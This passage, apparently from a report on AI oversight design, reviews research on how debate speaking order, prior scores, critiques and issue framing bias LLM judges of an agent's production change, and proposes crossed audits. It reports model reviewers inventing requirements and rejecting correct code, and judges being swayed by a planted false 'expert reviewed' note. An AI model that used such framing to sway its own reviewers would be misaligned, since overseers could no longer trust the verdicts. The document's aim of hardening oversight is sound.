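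The formats also differ in how many speeches each side can answer. In a three-round simultaneous debate, each side can answer two of the other's speeches, and both final speeches go unanswered. In a sequential debate of the same length, the opener can answer two speeches and the respondent can answer three, so only the respondent's final speech goes unanswered.

### The respondent's advantage before a model judge

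In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried both formats on 145 questions without an agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, chose the winner.

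In the sequential format, each of the six pairings debated every question twice, with a different opener each time. That gives 290 debates per pairing, and the respondent should win about 145 of them if order doesn't matter. The respondent won more than half in every pairing, and by too large a margin to attribute to chance in all but one, o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The paper plots the win rates without printing them, but the minimum can be inferred from the significance test. A side needs about 162 wins out of 290, or 56%, to pass the usual 5% threshold, and the five significant results passed that threshold easily. Even 56% would be a serious problem for someone designing a debate. If the same model won both debates on a question regardless of speaking order, the first and second speakers would get one win each. For second speakers to win 56% of debates overall, the second speaker must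 have won both debates on at least 12% of the questions.

Some of this may come from how the debaters got their sides. Before each sequential debate, the opener read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the opener's own views, and then chose which answer to defend. Openers often switched sides to suit the description, but the real judge had no such personality and was instructed to be objective.

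The respondent then had to defend the answer the opener hadn't chosen, which may often have been the one the real judge already preferred. That preference mattered a great deal, since Haiku picked the same answer in an average of 85.9% of the twelve sequential debates on each question, whoever argued for it. The debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which an opener trying to please an imaginary judge often didn't do. This explanation is conjecture, because the experiment wasn't designed to test it, but if it is right, the respondent's advantage came partly from the opener wrongly guessing what the judge preferred.

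The simultaneous debates avoided this problem because every debater defended both answers and the judge read the speeches in both orders. But Carro and colleagues measured the judge's preference for a slot only in the sequential debates, so their results don't show how much of the advantage came from being able to reply.

The format also affected which debater looked stronger. The researchers scored the models with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly ahead of GPT-4o in sequential debate (−54 to −60), but GPT-4o was well ahead in simultaneous debate (−35 to −88). A company that uses debates to rank models could therefore get a different ranking just by changing the format. Carro and colleagues avoided sequential debate in their later study because of the respondent's advantage.

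Older model judges also favored the last speaker. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge 1,300 debates between people on debate.org. They balanced the set so that the last speaker had won the audience vote in exactly half the debates. With the debaters labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker about 64% of the time and GPT-4 about 55%.

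GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also favored the candidate listed second in the question, a position bias separate from the effect of who spoke last. They favored the label B over A too. A designer who reverses the speeches but always asks "did A or B win?" therefore removes only the effect of speaking order, and a result that looks fair may be due to two biases cancelling out.

Position bias seems to depend on the judge's ability. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, swapping the order changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy most and had little effect on people who had read a debate. The researchers had selected these 21 people for agreeing with each other and explaining themselves well, so they may have read more carefully than most. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes gave opposite verdicts in the two orders with more than 98% confidence in both, so it is still necessary to test both orders when a judge reports high confidence.

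### When the opponent decides

In *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026), a study of the effects of rudeness, pairs of agents argued over motions such as a ban on gambling, and the agent that started won more than half of the debates. It won 68% or 69% of debates between copies of Llama 3.1 405B, depending on which side of the motion it argued. It won 66% with GPT-OSS 120B and between 58% and 62% with Mistral 24B.

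In these debates, each agent tried to convince the other, and no judge picked a winner. *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, 2025) describes the procedure, which the later study reused. The debate ends when one agent replies "convinced" or when a moderator model decides that the two now agree. The later paper doesn't define a win, but under these rules it almost certainly means that the other agent was convinced. The 58% to 69% figures therefore seem to measure how often an opponent gives way, and they don't directly measure how a neutral judge would rule.

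Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest two causes. The first argument may act as an anchor, or training on human approval may have made the models too ready to agree. Their experiment tests neither explanation.

Other work on groups of agents has the same limitation, because the participants give the verdicts themselves. *When Order Matters* (2026) studies first-speaker bias in teams of three agents that speak in turn and settle the answer by majority vote. Only the first agent's first answer is independent, because every later speaker has read what came before. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares simultaneous and turn-by-turn discussion.

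In a debate for oversight, the respondent usually can't concede. Carro and colleagues, for example, told their debaters not to concede or abandon their side. But a respondent can defend its side and still accept the opener's framing, and a model that tends to agree with whoever spoke first may do so more often. None of these studies measured this. If it happens, a judge with no preference for either speaking position could still decide the case on the opener's terms.

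### Why the results point in different directions

| Experiment | Who decided | Could the second speaker answer the first in the same round? | Which slot did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, all debates | 369 people | No | First, 61% |
| The same study, plain debates only | 6 model judges | No | Second, 15 of 24 verdicts |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Second, over 56% in five of six pairings |
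| Liu, Liu and He | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Yes | Last, 64% and 55% |
| Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold | Apparently the opposing agent | Yes | First, 58% to 69% |

In the plain detective debates, people leaned towards the first speaker and models towards the last, although both read the same words. The evidence that models favour the last speaker is weak, though. If each of their 24 verdicts were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would turn up about 30% of the time.

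There is also evidence that people can favour the last speaker. Liu, Liu and He report that the debate.org audience picked the last speaker as the winner in 67.5% of 6,058 debates. The side opposing the motion spoke last in about 78% of such debates, so the audience may have preferred that side's arguments rather than its place in the speaking order. Still, people clearly don't pick the first speaker in every format.

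The chance to reply might explain the difference. The last speaker on debate.org had read the opponent's final speech and could rebut it. In the detective debates, the second speaker's text came last, but that speaker had never seen the rebuttal printed above it. Perhaps speaking last helps only a speaker who can answer the opponent. This is conjecture, but it fits the three experiments in which people or Claude 3.5 Haiku judged.

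Length may matter too, but only indirectly. The detective debaters made accusations of three to five sentences and rebuttals of five to seven. The debate.org exchanges averaged about 1,575 words, and the debates Haiku judged could reach about 1,200. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model of human judgment, complicated material favours the latest item, but a long series of items does not. The longer debates may also have been more complicated, which would fit the human results, but nobody measured their complexity. It is unknown whether the same prediction applies to a model judge, which receives the whole transcript at once.

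No study varied these factors one at a time. To do so, a researcher could show human and AI judges a set of simultaneous debates with the speeches in both orders. The researcher could then let the second speaker rewrite each speech after seeing the first speaker's, and measure how much the verdicts changed. Until then, a designer has no basis for predicting which speaking position a particular judge will favour.

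### A format for the production case

Suppose the company wants a model judge to decide whether the agent's change to the live system was acceptable. The company doesn't know which speaking slot the judge favours, so it needs a format that lets it check this in every case, which suggests a simultaneous debate. The blind first round also keeps the respondent from adopting the opener's framing before stating its own, and neither side gets an extra reply.

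The agent's incident report complicates the speaking order because it exists before anyone can dispute it. If it counts as the defending side's first speech, the debate becomes sequential. The company can instead file the report as evidence alongside the logs and have both debaters read it before they write. The report also frames the issue, so the judge should settle the issue statement before seeing it.

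Three short rounds suit this dispute. Each side states what the case is about, then attacks the other's account, then defends its own. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds for a similar reason, but their model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell markedly after the second. A company with a weak judge should first try two rounds on old cases.

Debaters who argue simultaneously may not answer each other's points. In 26% of the wrong human verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, the correct debater hadn't responded adequately to its opponent. The instructions for the second round should therefore require each side to quote the other's main point and answer it. If the accusing side says that the approval rule decides the case, the defending side has to explain why it doesn't, rather than just repeat that the checkout works.

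Both closing speeches go unanswered, which tempts each side to save a new claim for the end. Liu and colleagues banned new evidence from their rebuttals, and the company can do the same. A simple program could flag any log entry that first appears in a closing speech.

The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) describes a mixed format that alternates between simultaneous and sequential phases. According to the survey, the simultaneous phases keep the contributions diverse and the sequential ones help the agents converge. But the company doesn't need its debaters to agree, and even one sequential round would stop it from reversing the transcript.

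The judge should decide each case four times. It reads the transcript in both speaking orders and, for each, answers the final question twice, once with "acceptable" listed first and once with "unacceptable" listed first. Varying the two separately keeps a preference for the first option from masking a preference for the last speaker. If all four verdicts agree, the result stands; otherwise, a person decides.

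This still takes fewer model calls than a sequential debate with the same protection. Three simultaneous rounds need six speeches, and each case takes ten model calls in total. A sequential debate has to run twice so that each side opens once, which takes twelve speeches and four verdicts, or 16 calls. For a thousand cases, that is 10,000 calls against 16,000. The simultaneous debate is also faster because both sides can write at the same time.

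The company should plan for the disagreements. If its judge gives one slot 56% of the wins, swapping the speeches must change the verdict in at least 120 of a thousand cases, by the same arithmetic as for Haiku. The real number would be higher, because some verdicts would flip the other way and some would change by chance.

Some reviews must be sequential, for instance when the respondent needs to test the opener's exact claim. In those cases, the company should assign the sides instead of letting the opener choose, and hold the debate once in each order. If the verdicts differ, a person should read both transcripts, because either the order or the arguments could have caused the difference.

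A human reviewer who rereads a case will remember the first reading. Two reviewers could instead read it in opposite orders, or the company could randomise the order and track how often the first speaker wins. With a thousand cases, the company could measure that rate to within about three percentage points, easily enough to distinguish 61% from 50%. With a hundred, the margin is about ten points. Randomising stops the order from helping the same side every time, but it doesn't correct any individual verdict.

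It would be a mistake to set the speaking order by a sense of fairness, as German courts do when they give the defendant the last word. Letting the agent speak last could be enough to win its case before a judge like Claude 3.5 Haiku, but might have lost the case before the readers of the detective stories.

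## Showing a reviewer earlier scores and critiques

An earlier review of the production change, such as "unapproved, 3 out of 10", gives the next reviewer both an anchor and part of a frame before either side has argued. Researchers have tested such anchors on model judges, but the evidence on frames is less direct and comes mostly from critiques of code.

### A failing score from last time

In many automated pipelines, one model writes an answer, a judge scores it, and a failing answer goes back for revision. The old score often stays in the prompt when the judge scores the next version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how the old score affects the judge.

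The researchers used 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. For each task, GPT-5.2 wrote one answer meant to be competent but not exceptional. Eight model judges scored the same answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt gave no history, and another said that the answer was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99. They tested four randomness settings and made 100 calls for each combination of judge, answer, prompt and setting. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced a usable score.

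| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.19 |

(Both columns compare the prompt containing a prior score with the one that gave no history.)

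Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw a prior score. The change for the eighth, Llama 3.1 8B, was too small to distinguish from zero. Many answers were close to the pass mark, so a drop of less than half a point made GPT-4.1 reject many more of them. In a revision loop, an answer could therefore fail because an earlier draft failed.

It isn't clear that the judges were moving their scores towards the prior score. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision and 4.36 when it saw a prior score. Whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, so GPT-4.1 may have been reacting only to the fact that the text had failed before. On one of the summaries, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, as expected from ordinary anchoring.

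Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels, using 441 items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. The system's original classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it reviewed the items without any history, but only 25 (48% fewer) when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label.

The researchers put a wrong label in the prompt for the 219 items that the classifier had got right, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.18%) of the 167 items it had judged correctly without a label. A company that adds a second review to catch the first reviewer's mistakes could lose about half the benefit by showing the second reviewer the first one's answer.

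### Telling the judge to ignore it

The researchers tried two remedies on one summary, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In one, they told the model to work through the criteria step by step, and in the other, they told it to disregard prior scores and revision history.

| Instruction | Average score with no history | With a prior score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
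| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction removed the effect. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have made it worse, but the gap grew because reasoning raised the score when the reviewer saw no history. Reasoning hardly changed the score when the reviewer could see an earlier one.

The warning worked better on the labels. With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed at 74.4%, plus or minus about five points, when the researchers attached wrong labels to items the classifier had got right. On the items the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 made 66 corrections without seeing the old label, 50 with the label and the warning, and 25 with the label alone. The warning is worth including when the history has to stay in the prompt, but removing the history is safer.

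### When an earlier score is worth knowing

This experiment used only prior scores below the pass mark, so it can't show whether a high score would make a judge more lenient. The prompt with a prior score also included an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole effect. Separating the two would require a similar prompt containing an irrelevant number. The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges would need to be tested separately.

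The judges could not have known that the prior scores were random. Like a prosecutor's demand, a real score from a competent reviewer can be worth considering. The score is less useful in a revision loop because the writer has since changed the draft it describes.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave five model judges a scored reference answer to compare with the one they were judging. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, three of the judges tended to give the new answer a similar score. A reference with full marks (5) changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, but it brought the judges closer to human ratings. The comparison was with a prompt that had no reference answer, so the answer itself may have helped more than its score.

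*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes deliberately using a judge's sensitivity to earlier scores, by showing it a scored example from the same category so that it applies the scale more consistently. A company could do the same with an old incident whose severity everyone agrees on. The example would show the judge what a severity of 3 looks like without suggesting that the present case is also a 3.

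### What a critique leaves out

A critique gives the next reviewer more to work with than a score because they can check its claims. It also directs their attention to particular parts of the work. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of an earlier critique on 29 professional developers. It compared 24 reviews written from scratch with 24 that started from a ChatGPT review, all of small programs with deliberately planted faults.

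ChatGPT's reviews named 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from those reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who started with nothing, so they seem to have gained almost nothing from the reviews. If each developer had instead found half the faults alone and then added the ones ChatGPT named, the combined total would have been about 71%, assuming the two missed faults independently. The real figure would probably be lower, since a fault that is hard for one reviewer is often hard for another.

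The comments suggest why. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371, mostly near the places ChatGPT had flagged. The developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews reported more problems on average (11.8 against 7.7), but the extra ones were mostly minor. The experiment was small, and its statistical estimates are consistent with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a given fault.

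A third group of developers received a review that named every planted fault, and they usually kept all of those faults in their own reviews. A complete critique is therefore very useful, but the reviewer can't tell in advance whether it is complete.

Reviewers who see the same critique may also give more similar scores. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have led the four to weigh the same issues, but one paper and eight ratings are too little evidence to establish that.

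People may not notice this influence. The defence lawyers in the courtroom anchoring research didn't report being moved by the prosecutor's demand. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot in which AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI-written reviews to its human ones. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and organisers who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, and 49.4% thought it had missed points that a human would have caught. The survey can't settle how much the reviews mattered, because respondents could only report influence they noticed.

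Critics can also turn people away from a good option. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI sometimes advised against a good treatment plan. The share of participants choosing such a plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, though the advice had little effect on the overall quality of decisions.

For model judges, the closest evidence is the drop in checking that Elasky and colleagues found. A critique about the missing approval would plausibly lead a reviewer to check the approval records instead of the checkout logs, but neither Elasky's group nor Tufano's compared rival critiques of the same case.

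### Reviewers who find faults in correct code

The critique may be wrong, and the way someone asks for it can make errors more likely. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether code met its requirements, using more than 700 programming tasks that each had a correct program and a faulty one. With one prompt, the models had to answer only yes or no. With another, they also had to give an explanation, and with the longest, they had to explain any failure and fix the code.

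The table shows how often each model rejected correct code on one of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Verdict only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

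Every model rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and it made Gemini and Mistral slightly less likely to reject correct code. The stricter prompts did help models catch some extra faults. GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs when it gave only a verdict and none under the other two prompts. That is a small gain for so many false alarms, but a company might accept that if one missed fault could take down its shop.

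In nearly half of the false rejections, the model mainly objected that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the model invented a requirement. A reviewer of the production change could do the same by faulting the agent for not notifying a manager when no rule required it. The next reviewer, who saw that critique, would then start by assuming that the agent had broken a rule.

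A critique that correctly rejects faulty code can still lead the next reviewer to look for the fault in the wrong place. When the models rightly rejected such code under the longest prompt, their explanations almost always described the symptom correctly, such as a wrong output, but identified the type of fault only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks. GPT-4o graded the explanations.

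Jin and Chen reduced the false alarms with a filter that ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix through tests. If the original passed, the filter usually overturned the rejection. On the tasks in the table, the average rate of false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. But the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which are close to an answer key, and few real reviews have one. In the production case, if a critic claims that the settings change broke something, the company can run a simpler check by trying the old and new settings on a copy of the system.

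People can react to a request for corrections in the opposite way. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. That half rejected fewer figures than the other half. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy didn't fall.

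Rejecting something is more work for a person who must also supply a correction. A model doesn't have that reason to avoid rejecting, and it may take the request for a correction as a hint that something needs fixing. This explanation is a guess, but both results are reasons to ask for a correction only after the reviewer has given a first verdict.

### Before or after the reviewer decides

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to read witness statements from three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The statements in each case pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. Participants also saw a supposed AI's assessment of each case, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half saw it before giving their own judgement and half saw it afterwards.

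In the third case, where the advice was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. In the other two cases, where the advice was good, 63.2% of those who saw it first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. Hiding the advice from reviewers therefore protects them from its mistakes but also deprives them of its help when it is right.

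Two thirds of the people who judged the case before seeing the AI's advice got it right. After they saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right final answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who saw the advice from the start. Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong answer, and most of those who got the case wrong chose "medium". The researchers could detect the drop in the judge-first group only because they had also recorded its initial answers.

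In other tasks, people who have already decided can be too reluctant to change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. People switched only 34% of the time when the AI disagreed with their first answer and was right. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

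By a rough calculation from their averages, showing the advice would fix about seven wrong first answers in every hundred cases and make about three right ones wrong. Another 14 would stay wrong even though the AI had the right answer. So revealing the advice is usually worthwhile, but a reviewer's refusal to change their answer is weak evidence that the critic was wrong.

Berger and colleagues found that hiding the AI's answer from people was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing it to them as advice. A person and the AI answered separately, and if they disagreed, a second person decided without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers calculated this result from existing answers instead of running the procedure live. The procedure needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, it was less accurate than showing people the advice, because independent people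 often made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was right 77% of the time in these data, so a company whose critic is less reliable shouldn't expect the same gain.

### Recording both verdicts

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an automated review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own comments. The production change could use the following procedure.

1. The reviewer reads the issue statement and the evidence, with earlier scores, verdicts and critiques removed, and saves a verdict.
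2. The company reveals the critique, but not its score.
3. The reviewer marks each claim in the critique as confirmed, contradicted or not settled by the file, then checks for relevant facts that the critique left out.
4. The reviewer saves a final verdict and gives a reason for keeping or changing the first one, citing a log entry or a passage of the policy.

Researchers who study advice-taking already use a similar sequence, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the judge-advisor system. Comparing the two verdicts shows how much the advice moved someone. Step 3 adds a search for omitted facts because the developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews found little that it had missed. The advice-taking studies didn't test this addition.

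Step 4 requires a reason either way so that agreeing with the critique takes as much work as rejecting it. Neither "The critic is right" nor "I still disagree" is an adequate reason. If the first reviewer knew something that isn't in the file, they should add it to the critique as a claim that someone can check, because a severity score can't convey it.

Unlike a person, a model judge can give the company one verdict without the critique and, in a separate call, another with the critique but without access to the first verdict. It then can't anchor on its earlier answer. If the verdicts differ, a person should look for the log entry or policy passage that explains why, though some verdicts change at random. The first call should ask only for the facts and a verdict, since asking the judge to find and fix faults might lead it to introduce some.

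The company should check a sample of the revised verdicts and count those that corrected a mistake separately from those that introduced one. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counts a reviewer's fixes and regressions to programs in this way. If the critique corrects ten verdicts and makes ten correct ones wrong, overall accuracy stays the same, so it won't reveal the new mistakes. The sample should include changes that were clearly acceptable, because a critic who finds fault with everything will seem accurate if all the changes are bad.

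Reviewers may not welcome the extra step of writing first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, tried two AI review tools and generally preferred to see the AI's review upfront, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The company could reserve the full procedure for cases where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. Asking people to write first is at least workable. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports that reviewers for ICLR, another AI conference, received AI feedback only after writing their reviews, though the feedback was about the review and not the paper.

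The recorded reason matters most when the critique changes which issue decides the verdict. Suppose a reviewer first finds the production change acceptable because the checkout works and nothing broke, then reads a critique about the missing approval and switches the verdict to unacceptable. No fact about the change is in dispute, so the reviewer can't justify the new verdict by citing the log. The reviewer has to cite the policy passage that makes approval the deciding issue and explain why they overlooked it at first.

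## Testing whether the verdict follows the frame

To find out how many of its verdicts depend on who stated the issue, the company has to give the same judge the same disputes again with the other side's issue statement, and count the verdicts that change. It can't get that count from a written reason, which can only explain why one reviewer changed one verdict.

### A crossed audit

The test has to vary which side opens independently of whose issue statement the judge receives. If each side always opens with its own issue statement, the two change together, and collecting more data can't separate their effects. A crossed design avoids this by trying every combination on the same cases.

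Suppose the company has 200 past disputes like the one over the production change. In each, Side A makes the accusation and wants the case judged on permissions, while Side B defends against it and wants the case judged on outcomes. The audit has four steps.

1. Write three issue statements for each dispute: A's, B's, and a neutral one that names both issues and refers the judge to the review policy. The final question, whether the agent's action was acceptable, stays the same.
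2. Hold one simultaneous debate per dispute. Tell both debaters to cover the permissions and the outcome, and not to argue about which of them decides the case.
3. Give the judge each transcript in both speaking orders and with each of the three statements, which makes six versions of every dispute.
4. Run every version twice, in separate calls with identical input.

With three rounds of speeches, this takes 1,200 speeches and 2,400 verdicts. Step 2 confines the frame to the issue statement, so the order effect measures little besides speaking order. A real opening speaker would also press the frame in their speech, so the effect could be larger in live debates.

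The three statements must differ only in the issue, or the audit will measure how forceful they are. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested what makes a misleading note effective. Their judges could run code and query databases to check an AI agent's work, and the prompt included a false note that an expert had already reviewed it. (The note gave a verdict, so it was closer to an anchor than a frame.) With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, a note worded as an assertion had far more effect than one worded as a request to check. Confident wording and an expert source also increased the effect. The note had roughly half as much influence in the middle of the agent's record as in the system prompt or at the end. The company should therefore give its three statements the same length, certainty, source and place in the prompt.

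The speeches in a sequential debate answer one another, so the company can't reorder them and has to hold the debate again with the other side opening. The speeches will also vary from one debate to the next, and rerunning the judge on an old transcript misses that variation. To get a baseline for this noise, the company has to hold some debates twice with the same side opening.

### Reading the four main results

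Suppose side A wins the following shares of the 200 disputes.

| | A's question | Neutral statement | B's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A opens** | 70% | 57% | 55% |
| **B opens** | 60% | 47% | 45% |

Giving the judge A's question instead of B's raises side A's share by 15 points, regardless of who opens. Side A gains another 10 points if it opens, with either question. A company that had only tested each side opening with its own question would have found a 25-point gap (70% versus 45%), but could not have known that the question accounted for more of it than the speaking order.

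The neutral column shows the judge's default verdict. A's question moves the verdict 13 points from that default and B's moves it only 2, so the judge was probably already deciding by something close to B's question. But the neutral statement may lean towards B, and someone should check that before blaming the judge.

A judge might also follow an issue statement more readily when the side that benefits from it speaks first. The frame effect would then be larger in one row than in the other. Here it is 15 points in both, but with 200 disputes, the margin of error on the difference between the two effects would be around nine points, so the audit could easily miss a modest interaction.

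The 15 points need a margin of error too. The judge saw each dispute under both questions, so the company can sort the disputes by whether and how the verdict changed. These are the results when A opens.

| | A wins under B's question | B wins under B's question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A wins under A's question** | 102 | 38 | 140 |
| **B wins under A's question** | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| **Total** | 110 | 90 | 200 |

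Only the 46 disputes with different verdicts tell us anything about the effect of the question. Of these, 38 moved to A under A's question and 8 moved away, a net change of 30 disputes, or 15%. If *b* and *c* are the two kinds of change and *n* is the number of disputes, the standard error of the net change is:

*√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(46 − 4.5) / 200 = 0.032*

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.7 to 21.3 points. Treating the two columns as separate groups of disputes would have widened the margin to 9.4 points. By McNemar's test, if changes in the two directions were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 8 would occur about once in 100,000 audits.

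This calculation assumes the disputes are independent. If thirty of them come from one badly configured agent, they count for much less than thirty separate incidents, and the true margin is wider.

### Flips beyond the judge's own noise

The net effect is 15 points, but the flip rate is 46 out of 200, or 23%. Some of those flips would have happened anyway. Suppose the judge disagrees with itself on 8% of disputes when given identical input twice. Subtracting that 8% from the 23% leaves 15 points of flips that noise doesn't explain, with a rough 95% interval of 8 to 22.

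These numbers could all be explained if the question always decided the verdict in 30 disputes and the verdict flipped at random in another 16, eight times each way. The eight verdicts that moved away from A under its own question would then be noise. Other mixtures could give the same totals.

The net effect would not show real flips if they cancelled out. Suppose 23 verdicts had moved towards A under A's question and 23 away from it, perhaps because the judge found A's statement heavy-handed in some disputes and reacted against it. Side A's share of wins would be the same under both questions, so the company would see no effect even though nearly a quarter of the verdicts had changed.

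Published results can hide how many verdicts changed. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels, such as the writer's ethnicity, to pairs of answers and swapped the labels. They define their main measure as the share of verdicts that change, but their tables report the net shift. For the ethnicity labels on factual answers, Gemma 3 27B has a net shift of zero, although 25% of its explanations mentioned the label. The zero could mean that no verdicts changed or that equal numbers changed in each direction.

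*JudgeSense* is the fullest attempt so far to separate the effect of wording from a judge's noise. It covers 25 judges and 880 items, each with two instructions that mean the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge answered both versions twice. The score is the judge's agreement across the two wordings minus its agreement with itself when the same wording is repeated, so it measures only the disagreement that wording adds. The experiment changed the wording but not the issue, though the same subtraction works for frames.

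When Claude Haiku rated how well summaries hold together on a five-point scale, its ratings matched 99.8% of the time on identical prompts and 79.2% of the time across wordings, so rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's ratings matched only 61.6% of the time across wordings, but they matched only 67.0% of the time on identical prompts, so rewording lowered agreement by 5.4 points.

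That doesn't make the DeepSeek model the more stable judge, because a judge that often disagrees with itself has less agreement to lose, and its noise can hide an effect of wording. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions where self-agreement is below 90%. In the other results, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points for the summary ratings, 5.7 for factual statements, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same developer, only the drops for summary ratings and factual statements clearly exceeded two points, the threshold for a meaningful effect that the researchers set after seeing the first judge's results.

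More than half of the loss for summaries came from the five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A company that asks for a severity score out of 10 should therefore expect more flips than one that asks for a yes or no, and the two rates aren't comparable.

The noise also depends on the software around the judge. Claude Haiku's self-agreement on the summaries was 99.8% when it received each item directly, but 68.4% when it ran inside an agent harness that gave it the items in batches. The company should measure self-agreement in the setup it uses for real reviews.

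A little algebra shows what the subtraction measures. Let *p* be the chance that side A wins a dispute under A's question, and *q* its chance under B's. Verdicts under the two questions disagree with probability *p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)*. Identical reruns disagree with probability *2p(1 − p)* under one question and *2q(1 − q)* under the other. Subtracting the average of those two leaves:

*(p − q)²*

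The excess flip rate is therefore the square of the shift in the judge's probabilities, averaged over the disputes, so small shifts add very little to it. Suppose A's question raised side A's chance from 50% to 65% in every dispute. The net effect would again be 15 points, but verdicts under the two questions would disagree 50% of the time and identical reruns 47.75% of the time. An audit of 200 disputes couldn't detect that excess of 2.25 points.

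The company therefore needs both figures, because the net effect misses flips that cancel out and the excess flip rate misses a slight shift in every case. In the worked example both are 15 points, so the question must be changing the verdict in some disputes and not affecting most of the others.

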